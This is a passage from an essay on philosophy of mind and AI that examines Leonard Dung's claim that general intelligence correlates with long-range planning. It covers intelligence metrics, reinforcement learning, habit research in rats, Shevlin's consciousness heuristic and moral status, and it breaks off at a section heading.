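# General intelligence and long-range coherent planning in animals and AI systems

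## What general intelligence, planning and coherence mean here

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task and environment with the same cognitive resources. Planning is choosing present actions for what they make possible later, using learned knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, online 2024, print 2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung writes that the ability to form coherent long-range plans "can be expected to correlate strongly" with general intelligence, in both animals and AI systems. If so, a more intelligent animal or a more capable AI system would tend to look further ahead and make plans whose parts fit together better.

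Dung examines which AI systems are agents and argues that agency has five dimensions, on each of which a system can score high or low. Minimal goal-directedness requires only that a system seek out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintain them when something disturbs it. Bacteria meet this standard, but pocket calculators don't. Autonomy is the extent to which a system starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned instead of what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to change the world without a human in between, which a language model that only outputs text lacks. The fourth dimension is planning. The fifth, intentionality, is acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that it involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons. Since one system can score higher than another on autonomy but lower on planning, Dung doubts that we can always say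 which of two systems is more of an agent.

Intelligence is not one of Dung's five dimensions of agency, so the claim links planning, which is one of them, to something outside his scheme. He spends little time on this link. Some pages later, in a list of conclusions from his account, he drops the hedge and writes that planning "correlates with general intelligence".

### General intelligence

Dung takes the term "general intelligence" from a 2020 paper by the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who uses it to mean, roughly, one system's competence across many kinds of task. Other researchers use it to mean rather different things.

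In psychology, general intelligence usually has a statistical meaning. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern that Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, rank among the most consistently replicated findings in the field. A single factor, g, can account for these correlations. It typically explains 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. But g describes differences among the people who took the tests, so a population with identical abilities would have no g, however intelligent its members were. Psychologists also disagree about whether g is a real attribute that causes good performance or only a summary of that performance. If it is only a summary,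 it makes little sense to ask whether g enables people to make longer plans.

A biologist who calls one species more intelligent than another is comparing species rather than individuals. Researchers can run a factor analysis across species as well as within one, but the resulting factors may have different causes. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of individual differences in a New World monkey, notes that positive correlations across primate species might come from shared cognitive mechanisms, as in humans, or from something spurious. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* uses a capital G for the factor computed from both of its species together and a small g for the factor within each.

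The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit a single agent of any kind. For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across "a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so its Υ is very low.

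Υ is uncomputable because K is. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that gives simpler ones more weight. The informal definition avoids both problems and suits animals and machines alike. Without the condition about using the same cognitive resources, however, it would count a box containing a thousand specialised programs as a general intelligence.

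### Planning, horizon and coherence

Dung gives a system a higher planning score the further ahead it can plan. He borrows the wording from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), whose measure is the degree to which a system is "designed/trained" to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long time horizon. His one change is to replace "designed/trained" with "able", so that the measure covers animals, which nobody designed, and focuses on what a system can do rather than what its builders intended. He keeps the original's "and/or" between deciding and predicting, which is a little loose. Read literally, the measure gives a very high score to a climate model that forecasts a century ahead but makes no decisions.

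Other definitions are even looser. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) follows the criteria of Chan and colleagues but describes long-term planning as working out an approach to a problem, drawing up a plan and carrying it out step by step. This description omits the time horizon, and it is so close to general problem-solving that we would expect it to correlate with intelligence.

Besides length, Dung requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an outcome has because it helps bring about another outcome. This condition comes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), which uses it to distinguish agents from other systems that learn. An image classifier learns, but its label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of a later one. A reinforcement learning system learns from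 a numerical reward, and its actions affect the next state of its environment.

Suppose such a system can take one unit of reward at once, which ends the round, or open a door for nothing and collect ten units behind it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Butlin discusses, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action, and after each step moves that estimate in the direction of

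$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and Q(s, a) is the estimate being revised. The first time through the door, the system learns only that the last action yields a reward of ten. The next time, that estimate raises the value of opening the door, which moves towards nine if γ is 0.9 and exceeds the single unit of reward available. The system's estimates now give opening the door instrumental value, although the system stores no prediction of what lies behind it.

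Butlin does not count a robot as an agent if its programmer gave it the best route through a maze. The robot's moves are instrumental, but it did not learn them. Dung agrees, because he thinks planning adds to agency only where there is some flexibility. He expects all mammals and a wide range of other animals to have this minimal kind of planning.

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, it takes outcomes into account when choosing. One way to measure it is with the discount factor γ. Legg and Hutter give the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is about 20 steps when γ = 0.95. At that discount, a reward of 0.7 counts for 0.42 if it is ten steps away and 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Whatever an agent's horizon, some task needs a longer one, as chess does for an agent whose five-step horizon is enough for noughts and crosses.

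The discount factor γ measures how much distant rewards weigh in an agent's choices, but not whether the agent can work out how to get them. An agent with γ = 0.999 and a poor grasp of its surroundings values distant rewards but can't plan effectively for them. The number of steps in a plan also differs from the time it spans. A chess program may look twenty moves ahead in a game that will end within the hour, while someone who signs up for a pension takes a single step that pays off forty years later.

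Coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions over time serve the same goals and do not undo one another. Dung writes of "coherent plans" without defining the word, but his behavioural test for long-term planning comes close to defining it. A system passes if it consistently acts in ways that achieve its goals over long horizons, at the expense of less important short-term goals. Coherence is separate from horizon, since a moth that flies at every lamp acts consistently without looking ahead. Coherent plans, which are all that Dung's phrase covers, also differ from coherent conduct, since a person can draw up a sensible ten-year plan on Monday and drop it on Thursday.

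### Goal-directed control and habit

Two different processes can produce behaviour that brings a later reward. In goal-directed, or model-based, control, the agent predicts what an action will bring about and weighs how much it wants that outcome. In habitual, or model-free, control, the agent repeats whatever has brought reward in that situation before, without predicting outcomes. The Q-learner at the door is model-free, whereas a program called R-Max, another of Butlin's examples, is model-based. R-Max learns tables of which state follows each action and how much reward each state brings, then calculates forward to a horizon, a fixed number of steps specified in its settings.

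Watching an animal collect its reward does not show whether its behavior is goal-directed or habitual. Experimenters test this with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters pair pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill and turns it against the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and still likes the food. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing, so the rats cannot learn by pressing that they no longer like the pellets. If the first group presses less than the controls, its rats must be combining two things they learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. If the first group presses just as much, the pressing is a habit. Bouton (2021) points out in *Context,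 attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such a rat keeps working for a pellet it would refuse to eat.

In the classic result, which *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* traces to Adams, rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* likewise reports that mice with limited training pressed less for a devalued food. But many studies have found no habit even after extensive training, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes, and work from Bouton's laboratory suggests one reason. When pressing produced food during only about half of the tones that signalled it, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, whereas other training methods can produce a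 habit after about 360 rewards. A habit did form when every tone brought at least one pellet.

So the same animal can press the same lever with or without foresight, depending on its training, and need not differ in intelligence. Both kinds of pressing meet Dung's minimum for planning, because in both cases the rat learned to press from the results of pressing. Dung classes the distinction as part of goal-directedness, but it also matters for long plans, since a habit is of little help with a sequence of steps that the agent has never carried out. A rat that passes the devaluation test has shown foresight about food that arrives within moments, which is far from planning over long time scales.

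### Three different correlations

Dung claims a correlation across animals and AI systems but does not specify what the data points are. If they are individuals of one species, the claim is that rats or people with higher g plan further ahead than others of their species. If each point is a species, the claim is that more generally intelligent species plan further ahead. If each point is an AI model, the claim is about models that do well across a broad set of benchmarks. Dung's wording fits the last two readings best, but he does not quantify "strongly" under any of the three.

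Evidence for one reading can be worthless for another. Take an invented set of nine animals from three species, each with an intelligence score and a planning horizon in hours:

| Species | Intelligence scores | Planning horizons, same order | Correlation within the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | −1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 6, 5 | −1 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 10, 9, 8 | −1 |

The species averages are 2 and 3 for A, 5 and 6 for B, and 8 and 9 for C, which is a perfect positive correlation. Within each species, however, the more intelligent animals plan less far ahead. When all nine animals are pooled, the correlation is +0.8, which would appear to support Dung if species were not recorded. The same problem can arise for AI systems when data from different model families are pooled.

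Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a real example from mental testing, where faster people tend to be more accurate, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes. Complete reversals are probably uncommon, and occurred in 1.67% of random tables in one simulation the paper cites. But the inference from species to individuals can fail without a reversal. Shuffling the horizons within each species until they bear no relation to the scores would still leave the species averages perfectly aligned.

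### How much of the claim is true by definition

Some of the correlation between intelligence and planning may follow from how the terms are defined. Dung writes that planning, even in its minimal form, depends on "a non-trivial degree of intelligence", citing Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022). Coelho Mollo calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive, where adaptive means that it changes appropriately in light of past interactions with the world. Dung's minimum for planning includes learning and some flexibility, and he holds that nothing can plan without being goal-directed, so anything that plans already has three of Coelho Mollo's four marks of intelligence. A sample ranging from systems that learn nothing to chimpanzees would therefore show some correlation by definition, because the systems at the bottom would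 score zero on planning and low on intelligence.

The fourth mark, generality, is the one that matters for general intelligence, and a system can plan without having it. DQN, a reinforcement learning system that reached human level on Atari video games, had to train on each game separately and lost its skill at one when it trained on another. It meets Dung's minimum standard for planning, but Coelho Mollo would not count competence at a single kind of task as general. AlphaGo, a Go program that Dung credits with some planning ability, is a similar case. Above that minimum, the definition of planning does not settle whether systems that plan further ahead are also more broadly competent.

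A definition of intelligence can build in a link to planning. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* quotes a much-cited definition, signed by 52 experts, that lists the ability to plan among the things intelligence involves. In a test battery based on that definition, planning scores will correlate with the total score partly because the total includes them.

Foresight also generally raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ. In their example, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times what resting would earn in that cycle. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves. If it instead maximises the sum of its next two expected rewards, it climbs, and in general its Υ increases.

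That guarantee covers only agents that are otherwise alike. Deep Blue searched many moves ahead, but Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and looks no further than the next reward. Butlin would object that Deep Blue's search is not learned planning, because programmers supplied its model of chess. Still, the example shows that a measure defined to favour foresight can rank a specialist that plans far ahead below a generalist that does not. Whether general intelligence and long-range planning correlate across agents is therefore an empirical question even on this definition.

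Dung seems to intend this as a prediction. He treats the dimensions other than goal-directedness as conceptually independent of one another, denies that agency reduces to intelligence, and writes "can be expected to". He gives no data to support the prediction. A fair test would take agents that all meet his minimum, measure their intelligence on tasks that require no planning, and check whether the more broadly competent ones also plan further ahead.

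## Shevlin's 2020 account of general intelligence and its use for consciousness and moral status

Dung cites one paper for his prediction, Shevlin's *General Intelligence* (2020), which is about consciousness. Shevlin proposes general intelligence as a rough sign of which AI systems might have experiences. He mentions animals once in the abstract and does not mention planning there.

### The argument for a heuristic

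In *To build conscious machines, focus on general intelligence*, a paper for a 2019 symposium, Shevlin asks how to tell whether a given animal or machine is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing red. He separates this from the questions of how a physical system can give rise to subjective states, which philosophers call the Hard Problem, and which cognitive mechanisms distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. Our treatment of animals depends partly on whether we judge them to be conscious, and he expects the same legal and ethical disputes over machines as their capacities come to resemble those of animals.

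Shevlin's 2020 argument starts from the number of rival theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when its content becomes available throughout the system, to memory, decision-making and speech. Higher-order theories require the subject to be aware of being in that state. Recurrent processing theory ties conscious vision to signals that return from higher visual areas of the brain to lower ones. A robot whose modules all share one memory store might meet the global workspace criterion but not the higher-order one. Recurrent processing theory was written for brains and gives little guidance about robots.

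Choosing one theory would still leave open which systems are conscious, because most theories can take a loose or a strict form, and the two forms give different answers. Shevlin (2024) calls this the "Specificity Problem" in *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*. For example, global workspace theory may cover quite simple machines if it requires only system-wide sharing of information, but it covers far fewer if it also requires working memory and the ability to report. Experiments seldom eliminate a theory, because rival theories often predict the same results and their defenders can usually explain away unfavorable ones.

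Shevlin accepts that scientists could wait. But people may soon have to decide whether some artificial agent can suffer, and many of the methods they use on humans and animals do not work on machines. For example, people can ask other humans what they feel. A language model trained on billions of human sentences about feelings will produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything, and its developers may have trained it not to. Shevlin therefore looks for an "ecumenical heuristic", a rule of thumb that people with different theories of consciousness could all use in the meantime.

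Shevlin says the heuristic should be intuitively plausible, theoretically neutral and scientifically tractable. He proposes general intelligence, which he defines as "a capacity for robust, flexible, and integrated cognition and behavior".

Shevlin's account has intuitive appeal. Most people would sooner attribute experiences to a crow than to a pocket calculator, even though the calculator is much better at arithmetic, and the crow has more of roughly what Shevlin's definition describes. The definition also doesn't depend on a mechanism specific to one theory of consciousness, and researchers can test how widely a system's abilities extend without first deciding whether it is conscious. Shevlin draws the modest conclusion that general intelligence would support "initial cautious estimations" of which artificial systems are the likeliest candidates for consciousness.

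Of the three conditions, tractability has the most independent support. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) treats generality as a matter of degree in an individual human, animal or machine. On this measure, a general system strongly tends to solve easy problems of any kind before hard ones. A chess computer is narrow because it solves some very hard problems but fails many easy ones. Generality therefore differs from capability, which is the difficulty of the problems a system can solve.

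That distinction causes some trouble for Dung's prediction. An agent that solves every easy problem and no hard ones would be highly general, but it couldn't make a coherent plan for next year if that is a hard problem. Generality in this narrower sense would therefore give little reason to expect long plans, so Dung's prediction needs a notion of general intelligence that includes capability as well as breadth.

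### Animals as the standard for machines

Shevlin had explained in more detail what he meant by general intelligence a year earlier, in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), a short *EMBO Reports* article with the philosophers Karina Vold and Marta Halina and the AI researcher Matthew Crosby. Like Legg and Hutter, they require general intelligence to be broad, but they also require that breadth to come from a single core set of cognitive resources. They take the success of Deep Blue and AlphaGo to show that playing chess or Go does not require general intelligence after all.

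Their examples of animal intelligence are the communication and social learning of bees, the long-range navigation of migratory birds, and the memory and tool use of corvids, the family that includes crows and jays. They are impressed partly by the difficulty of these feats and partly by the animals' ability to reach their goals when circumstances change. Migration is hard to connect to planning, though. A journey may take weeks, but to the extent that a bird inherits its direction and timing, the journey doesn't meet Butlin's condition that planning be learned.

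The article also explains why comparing species is difficult. The standard mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise itself, suits only animals with reasonable eyesight. An octopus can grasp a tool with an arm, while a fish or a bird has to use its mouth. Species also differ in inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. An animal may therefore fail a reasoning task because it lunged at the food, and researchers could easily mistake this for a failure to plan.

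For machines, Shevlin and his co-authors describe the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that had just opened. It rebuilt tasks from research on animal cognition in a simulated world with realistic physics. Agents had to obtain a reward, which might require getting round an obstacle, avoiding something harmful, remembering that a hidden object still exists, reasoning about causes, or planning. Beforehand, entrants could let their agents explore a "playground", but the agents did not see the test tasks, so they had to transfer what they had learned about how objects behave, much as a laboratory animal does when it meets a new apparatus.

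Planning is only one item on that list, so a researcher could leave it out of the intelligence score and test whether performance on the obstacle, hidden-object and causal tasks predicts success on tasks where the reward is many steps away.

Shevlin and colleagues suggest two further ways to compare minds. One is to classify them by the kinds of learning they can do. Many organisms can learn simple associations. Fewer, including bees, lizards and dogs, can learn by watching others of their species, and perhaps only humans and birds can use causal reasoning to work out how to complete a task. It is surprising that this last group leaves out the other apes. The result would be an "intelligence profile" with several dimensions.

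The other way is to measure three more abstract abilities, which suits systems that have no body to test:

- transfer, the use in one domain of information learned in another
- retention, keeping what one has learned over long periods
- error correction, improving on one's mistakes.

None of the three is a measure of how far ahead an agent looks. Retention is the most relevant, since an agent that soon forgets what it learns will have trouble with a plan that takes a month. Dung similarly says that a chatbot's ability to plan over longer periods is severely limited if it cannot carry knowledge from one conversation into the next. This is a reason to expect some link between general intelligence and planning, though an agent with an excellent memory may still not care about the future.

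In 2019, Shevlin and his co-authors judged that AI systems came nowhere near animals on any of the three measures. Like DQN, neural networks of the time commonly lost old skills when they learned new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers had begun to reduce it by locking the parameters that mattered most for the earlier task. But Shevlin and his co-authors thought even these advances were narrow, because each needed further work before it would apply elsewhere.

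That verdict is now out of date. Shevlin himself, in *Behaviourism's Revenge* (2025), describes AI as having moved within a decade from narrow-purpose tools to sophisticated systems. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that by reasonable standards some AI systems are already generally intelligent. The 2019 article had left open the possibility that bigger networks and more computing power were all that was missing.

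### What the citation supports

Dung cites Shevlin in the middle of the sentence, directly after "general intelligence" and before "of animals and AI systems". Writers usually put a reference there when it explains a term. On this reading, the citation is reasonable because Dung uses it to specify that he means general intelligence in Shevlin's sense and not g.

Shevlin's 2020 account would provide very little evidence for a correlation between general intelligence and long-range coherent planning. The thesis in its abstract connects general intelligence with consciousness, and Shevlin offers no measurements of planning, intelligence or how the two vary together. The 2019 article discusses bees, migratory birds and corvids, but they were chosen because they are impressive, which makes them useless as a sample. The only planning animal that Dung names in his table of dimensions is the scrub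 jay, which is also a corvid. A single family of birds that does well on both intelligence and planning is one data point, and showing a correlation also requires animals that do badly.

The definition might still support Dung's claim indirectly, through the word "integrated". If it means that each part of a system can use information held by the others, then an animal that combines its map of the territory, its memory of last winter and its present appetite has the materials for a plan, which it would lack if it kept them apart. But integration at one moment does not guarantee coherence over time, because an agent could use everything it knows in each decision and still pursue a different goal every day. The word "flexible" even counts slightly against the claim, since an agent that readily changes course may abandon its plans more often.

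### Objections to intelligence as a marker of consciousness

There is a separate dispute about whether general intelligence is a good sign of consciousness, and it affects what we can infer about the minds of systems that plan. Much of this dispute concerns the condition of theoretical neutrality.

In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021), the philosophers David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel examine two tests by Schneider that aim at similar neutrality. In one, which she developed with Edwin Turner, researchers keep an AI away from nearly all human talk about consciousness and then ask it about such things as surviving the deletion of its program. The AI passes if it readily grasps ideas like life after death or swapping bodies. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that this test has an "audience problem", because the only people who need it are those who worry that a machine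 could put on a convincing show without any experience, and they should also worry that such a machine could pass the test.

General intelligence has the same difficulty as evidence of consciousness. Someone who thinks silicon is the wrong material for consciousness will not change their mind because a silicon system is flexible as well as clever. There will always be a mechanical explanation of its flexibility, and the sceptic can hold that this explanation is complete without consciousness.

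Shevlin's proposal is easier to defend than Schneider's because it claims less. She wanted passing her test to be sufficient grounds for confidence, while he wants a first ranking of candidates. Udell and Schwitzgebel also say that neutrality comes in degrees and that no test could satisfy every theorist, and they mention Shevlin's heuristics as a related attempt. A ranking could help the many people who have no settled theory. It would not help those who reject machine consciousness outright, who are a large part of the audience that an ecumenical proposal is supposed to reach.

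Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, defines neutrality more precisely. A marker is "intensionally" ecumenical if its description mentions no particular theory, and "extensionally" ecumenical, the only kind worth having, if the various theories agree that it is evidence of consciousness.

His own example is trace conditioning, in which an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone, waits, and then blows a puff of air at the subject's eye, until the subject blinks at the tone alone. Some researchers think that learning across the gap requires consciousness, and in one experiment people distracted by a film did not learn the association. Fruit flies can learn across gaps of up to 20 seconds, and Gottlieb grants for the sake of argument that this learning requires a global workspace. It would then be a sign of consciousness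 under global workspace theory, but not under most higher-order theories, because a fly has no concept of itself or of its own mental states.

Gottlieb also holds that evidence of consciousness should have some explanatory connection to consciousness, and that a high probability is not enough. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, a man who takes his wife's birth control pills will almost certainly not become pregnant, but his taking them is no evidence of that, because the pills are not the reason. Gottlieb would count a theory for or against a marker only if it states how conscious perception differs from unconscious perception. This excludes panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter.

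By this standard, Shevlin's definition is intensionally ecumenical, since robustness, flexibility and integration belong to no particular theory. It is less ecumenical extensionally, because theories of consciousness differ on how closely general intelligence and consciousness are connected. Global workspace theory gives a reason to expect integrated, flexible behaviour from conscious systems. Recurrent processing theory holds that conscious vision depends on local feedback and that wider access to the information is a separate matter, so a system's general intelligence would be little evidence of whether it sees consciously. Higher-order theories imply that consciousness depends on whether the system represents its own mental states, which a flexible problem-solver may or may not do.

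One could reply that a heuristic needs less than Gottlieb demands. He concedes that many more theories could accept a marker that only needs to make consciousness more likely. Similarly, a doctor can sensibly send patients with a symptom for a scan without knowing how the disease causes it. This is a decent reply, but it depends on the symptom and the disease being correlated in the patients the doctor sees.

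A correlation between intelligence and consciousness in animals may not hold in AI systems. According to *Google could build a conscious AI in three months*, natural selection might have produced consciousness only in creatures that were also intelligent and flexible, perhaps because the architectures that support consciousness are most useful to such creatures. Engineers don't face this constraint, so they could build a system that is conscious but unintelligent, or one that is highly intelligent but has no conscious experience.

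A defender of Shevlin could say that if consciousness has a function in animals, such as making information available for many purposes at once, engineers who want flexible machines may end up building whatever performs that function. This is quite possible, but it assumes that the function of consciousness is to make information widely available, or something close to that, which global workspace theorists believe and others dispute. Strengthening the reason to expect the marker to work in machines therefore makes the heuristic less neutral between theories of consciousness, and I see no way for it to be both fully justified and fully neutral.

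By 2024 Shevlin had become more doubtful. He did not think the prospects for a truly theory-neutral test of machine consciousness were "particularly bright", citing Udell and Schwitzgebel's audience problem. He also doubted that methods from animal research would transfer. When a dog can do something that requires consciousness in humans, the similarity between their brains is some reason to think it requires consciousness in the dog too, but a machine may do the same thing in a different way. Shevlin now expects that changes in public attitudes, as people form closer relationships with AI systems, will settle the question if anything does, though what people come to believe could be wrong.

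### Chained correlations

Even if general intelligence is a moderately good sign of consciousness, and Dung is right that it tends to occur with long-range planning, it doesn't follow that systems which plan far ahead are more likely to be conscious. Some arithmetic shows how badly the inference can fail.

Let the correlation between planning and intelligence be *a*, and the correlation between intelligence and consciousness be *b*, both across the same set of systems. Intelligence accounts for only part of the variation in planning and part of the variation in consciousness. Let ρ be the correlation between the two parts left over, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The correlation between planning and consciousness is then

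$$r = ab + \rho\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the correlation between planning and consciousness is 0.25 + 0.75ρ, which can range from −0.5 to 1. It is 0.25 if the leftover parts are unrelated, and −0.5 if whatever makes a system plan better than its intelligence would predict also makes it less conscious than predicted. Engineers might cause this by adding a separate search program that improves a system's plans and replaces the processes its consciousness depended on.

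| Both correlations with intelligence | Lowest possible correlation between planning and consciousness | If the leftover parts are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

The two correlations guarantee that the third is positive only when their squares add up to more than 1. Even if "strongly" in Dung's claim meant a correlation of 0.9, which would be remarkably high, the correlation between intelligence and consciousness would still have to exceed about 0.44. Nobody knows whether it does, because nobody can measure consciousness across animals and machines without relying on the disputed markers.

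Researchers can treat planning as direct evidence of consciousness, without first inferring general intelligence from it. Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton do something like this in a 2020 paper that divides animal consciousness into several dimensions, one of which is the integration of experience over time. According to SelfAwarePatterns' summary, *Dimensions of animal consciousness* (2020), the evidence for this dimension includes tests of future planning and of episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. The inference then depends on a connection between planning and experience over time, and it is safer for animals than for machines, for the reasons Shevlin gave in 2024.

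### Planning and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, not only because it matters to someone else. On the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A mouse that can suffer would therefore have moral status even if it never thinks beyond its next meal, so planning would not be necessary. Dung suggests that planning may still affect what a being can lose.

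He reasons that a system with a high planning score can have long-term goals, which give it interests that a creature living only in the present lacks. Death frustrates those goals, which is arguably part of what makes death bad. Even if the death is painless, someone halfway through a medical degree loses the career they spent years working toward. An animal that wants only to eat and sleep loses future meals and naps, which may well matter, but death doesn't interrupt any long-term project.

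Dung refers here to *Practical Ethics*, where Peter Singer argues that a being that can see itself as existing over time can have preferences about its own future, and that killing it thwarts those preferences. A being that cannot see itself this way can still have an interest in avoiding pain, but killing it would not thwart any hopes or plans.

Singer's condition is much more demanding than Dung's minimum for planning. The Q-learner that learned to open a door met that minimum, although it had no preference about its future. Even goal-directed control does not require an agent to think of itself as the one who will enjoy the outcome. So a scale of plan length may miss how an agent represents its own future, which is what Singer cares about.

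The philosopher Gary Varner describes a category between the mouse and the medical student. In *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012), he reserves the word "person" for beings that understand their lives as a story. "Near-persons" cannot tell such a story but have a robust, conscious sense of their own past or future, and he values their lives more than those of merely sentient animals but less than those of persons. Evidence that an animal plans for its future would help to show that it is a near-person. But a near-person must be conscious by definition, and the same evidence from a machine would leave open whether the machine is conscious.

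Some philosophers think that agency could give a being moral status without consciousness. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues discuss this possibility alongside the more familiar argument from consciousness. The argument from agency has two premises: that a sufficiently robust kind of agency is enough for moral status, and that some AI systems will soon have the features that make up such agency, which may include certain forms of planning and reasoning. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that both premises are plausible enough to take seriously, but they don't claim that either is established.

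Dung doesn't commit himself to the first premise, and he sees a problem with basing it on planning. Whether an interest matters morally doesn't depend on whether it concerns this afternoon or the next decade. A program that manages a reservoir might release water according to its predictions for the next thirty years, which is further ahead than most human plans reach. If nothing can go well or badly for the program itself, switching it off in the second year may harm the people downstream, but it doesn't wrong the program, however far ahead it plans.

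Defenders of the agency route can agree that planning far ahead is not enough for moral status and point to a further ability. Dung suggests reflection. A being that considers its interests and decides to endorse them comes to care about them, and one might hold that the interests begin to matter for that reason. In his scheme, reflection belongs to intentionality, which may be low where planning is high. If reflection is required, a strong correlation between general intelligence and long-range planning would mean that more intelligent systems tend to have more distant goals, and so more to lose if they have moral status, but it would not settle whether they have it.

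## Theoretical reasons for and against a link

One could argue for Dung's prediction by showing that general intelligence is necessary for long-range planning, so that agents without it cannot plan far ahead, or that it is sufficient, so that agents with it will. If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, some intelligent agents may plan only for today, but intelligence and planning horizon can still have a sizeable correlation. Suppose that intelligence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across agents, and that each agent's horizon is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and its intelligence score. Many agents then plan much less far ahead than their intelligence permits, but the correlation is still about 0.65.

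### The cost of looking ahead

An agent that has *b* options at each step and looks *d* steps ahead has bᵈ sequences of actions to compare. With ten options per step, there are a million sequences for six steps and ten million for seven. If the agent compares them all, a computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, a study of human planning, gives the example of chess, which has thirty-odd moves available at each turn, and notes that planning a route or a meal poses the same problem.

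Long plans therefore need shortcuts. An agent can drop unpromising branches early (pruning), or stop at some depth and estimate how good the resulting position is. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* does both, using values stored from past experience in place of the branches it leaves unexplored. The accuracy of these values limits how good the search can be, so an agent that judges positions badly gains little by looking ahead to them.

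Abstraction can save far more. Someone planning a move abroad can first settle the order of the main stages, such as finding a job and then a flat, and work out the details of each stage later. *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* gives the arithmetic, which goes back to Richard Korf in 1987. A search for a solution of *n* steps takes up to about bⁿ operations, but if an abstract plan divides the problem into *k* parts with lengths n₁ to nₖ, the total is only

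$$b^{n_1} + b^{n_2} + \dots + b^{n_k} .$$

An agent with ten options at each of six steps has a million possible sequences to consider. Dividing the problem into three parts of two steps each reduces this to 300. The reduction depends on finding parts that the agent can solve separately, and in some domains abstract solutions don't provide them.

Tasks also differ in how much foresight they require. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's effective planning window, W, as the fewest steps an agent must look ahead to play optimally. For a task of T steps with A actions, some learning algorithm needs at most T²Aᵂ samples of experience. If a task has 100 steps, ten actions and a window of two, an agent can play it optimally by looking only two steps ahead, and the algorithm needs at most a million samples, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences.

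The search argument implies that long plans through unfamiliar situations with many branches require good judgement or abstraction. It doesn't imply that every long plan requires general intelligence. A chess program can plan many moves ahead using a judgement of positions that is useless outside chess, and the Q-learner from the first section could learn a long chain of doors by repetition, without any search. An agent needs general intelligence when it has to find good shortcuts in one new kind of task after another. Even then, general intelligence isn't sufficient for long-range planning, because an agent can use its shortcuts to reach near-term goals sooner without ever considering distant ones.

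### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

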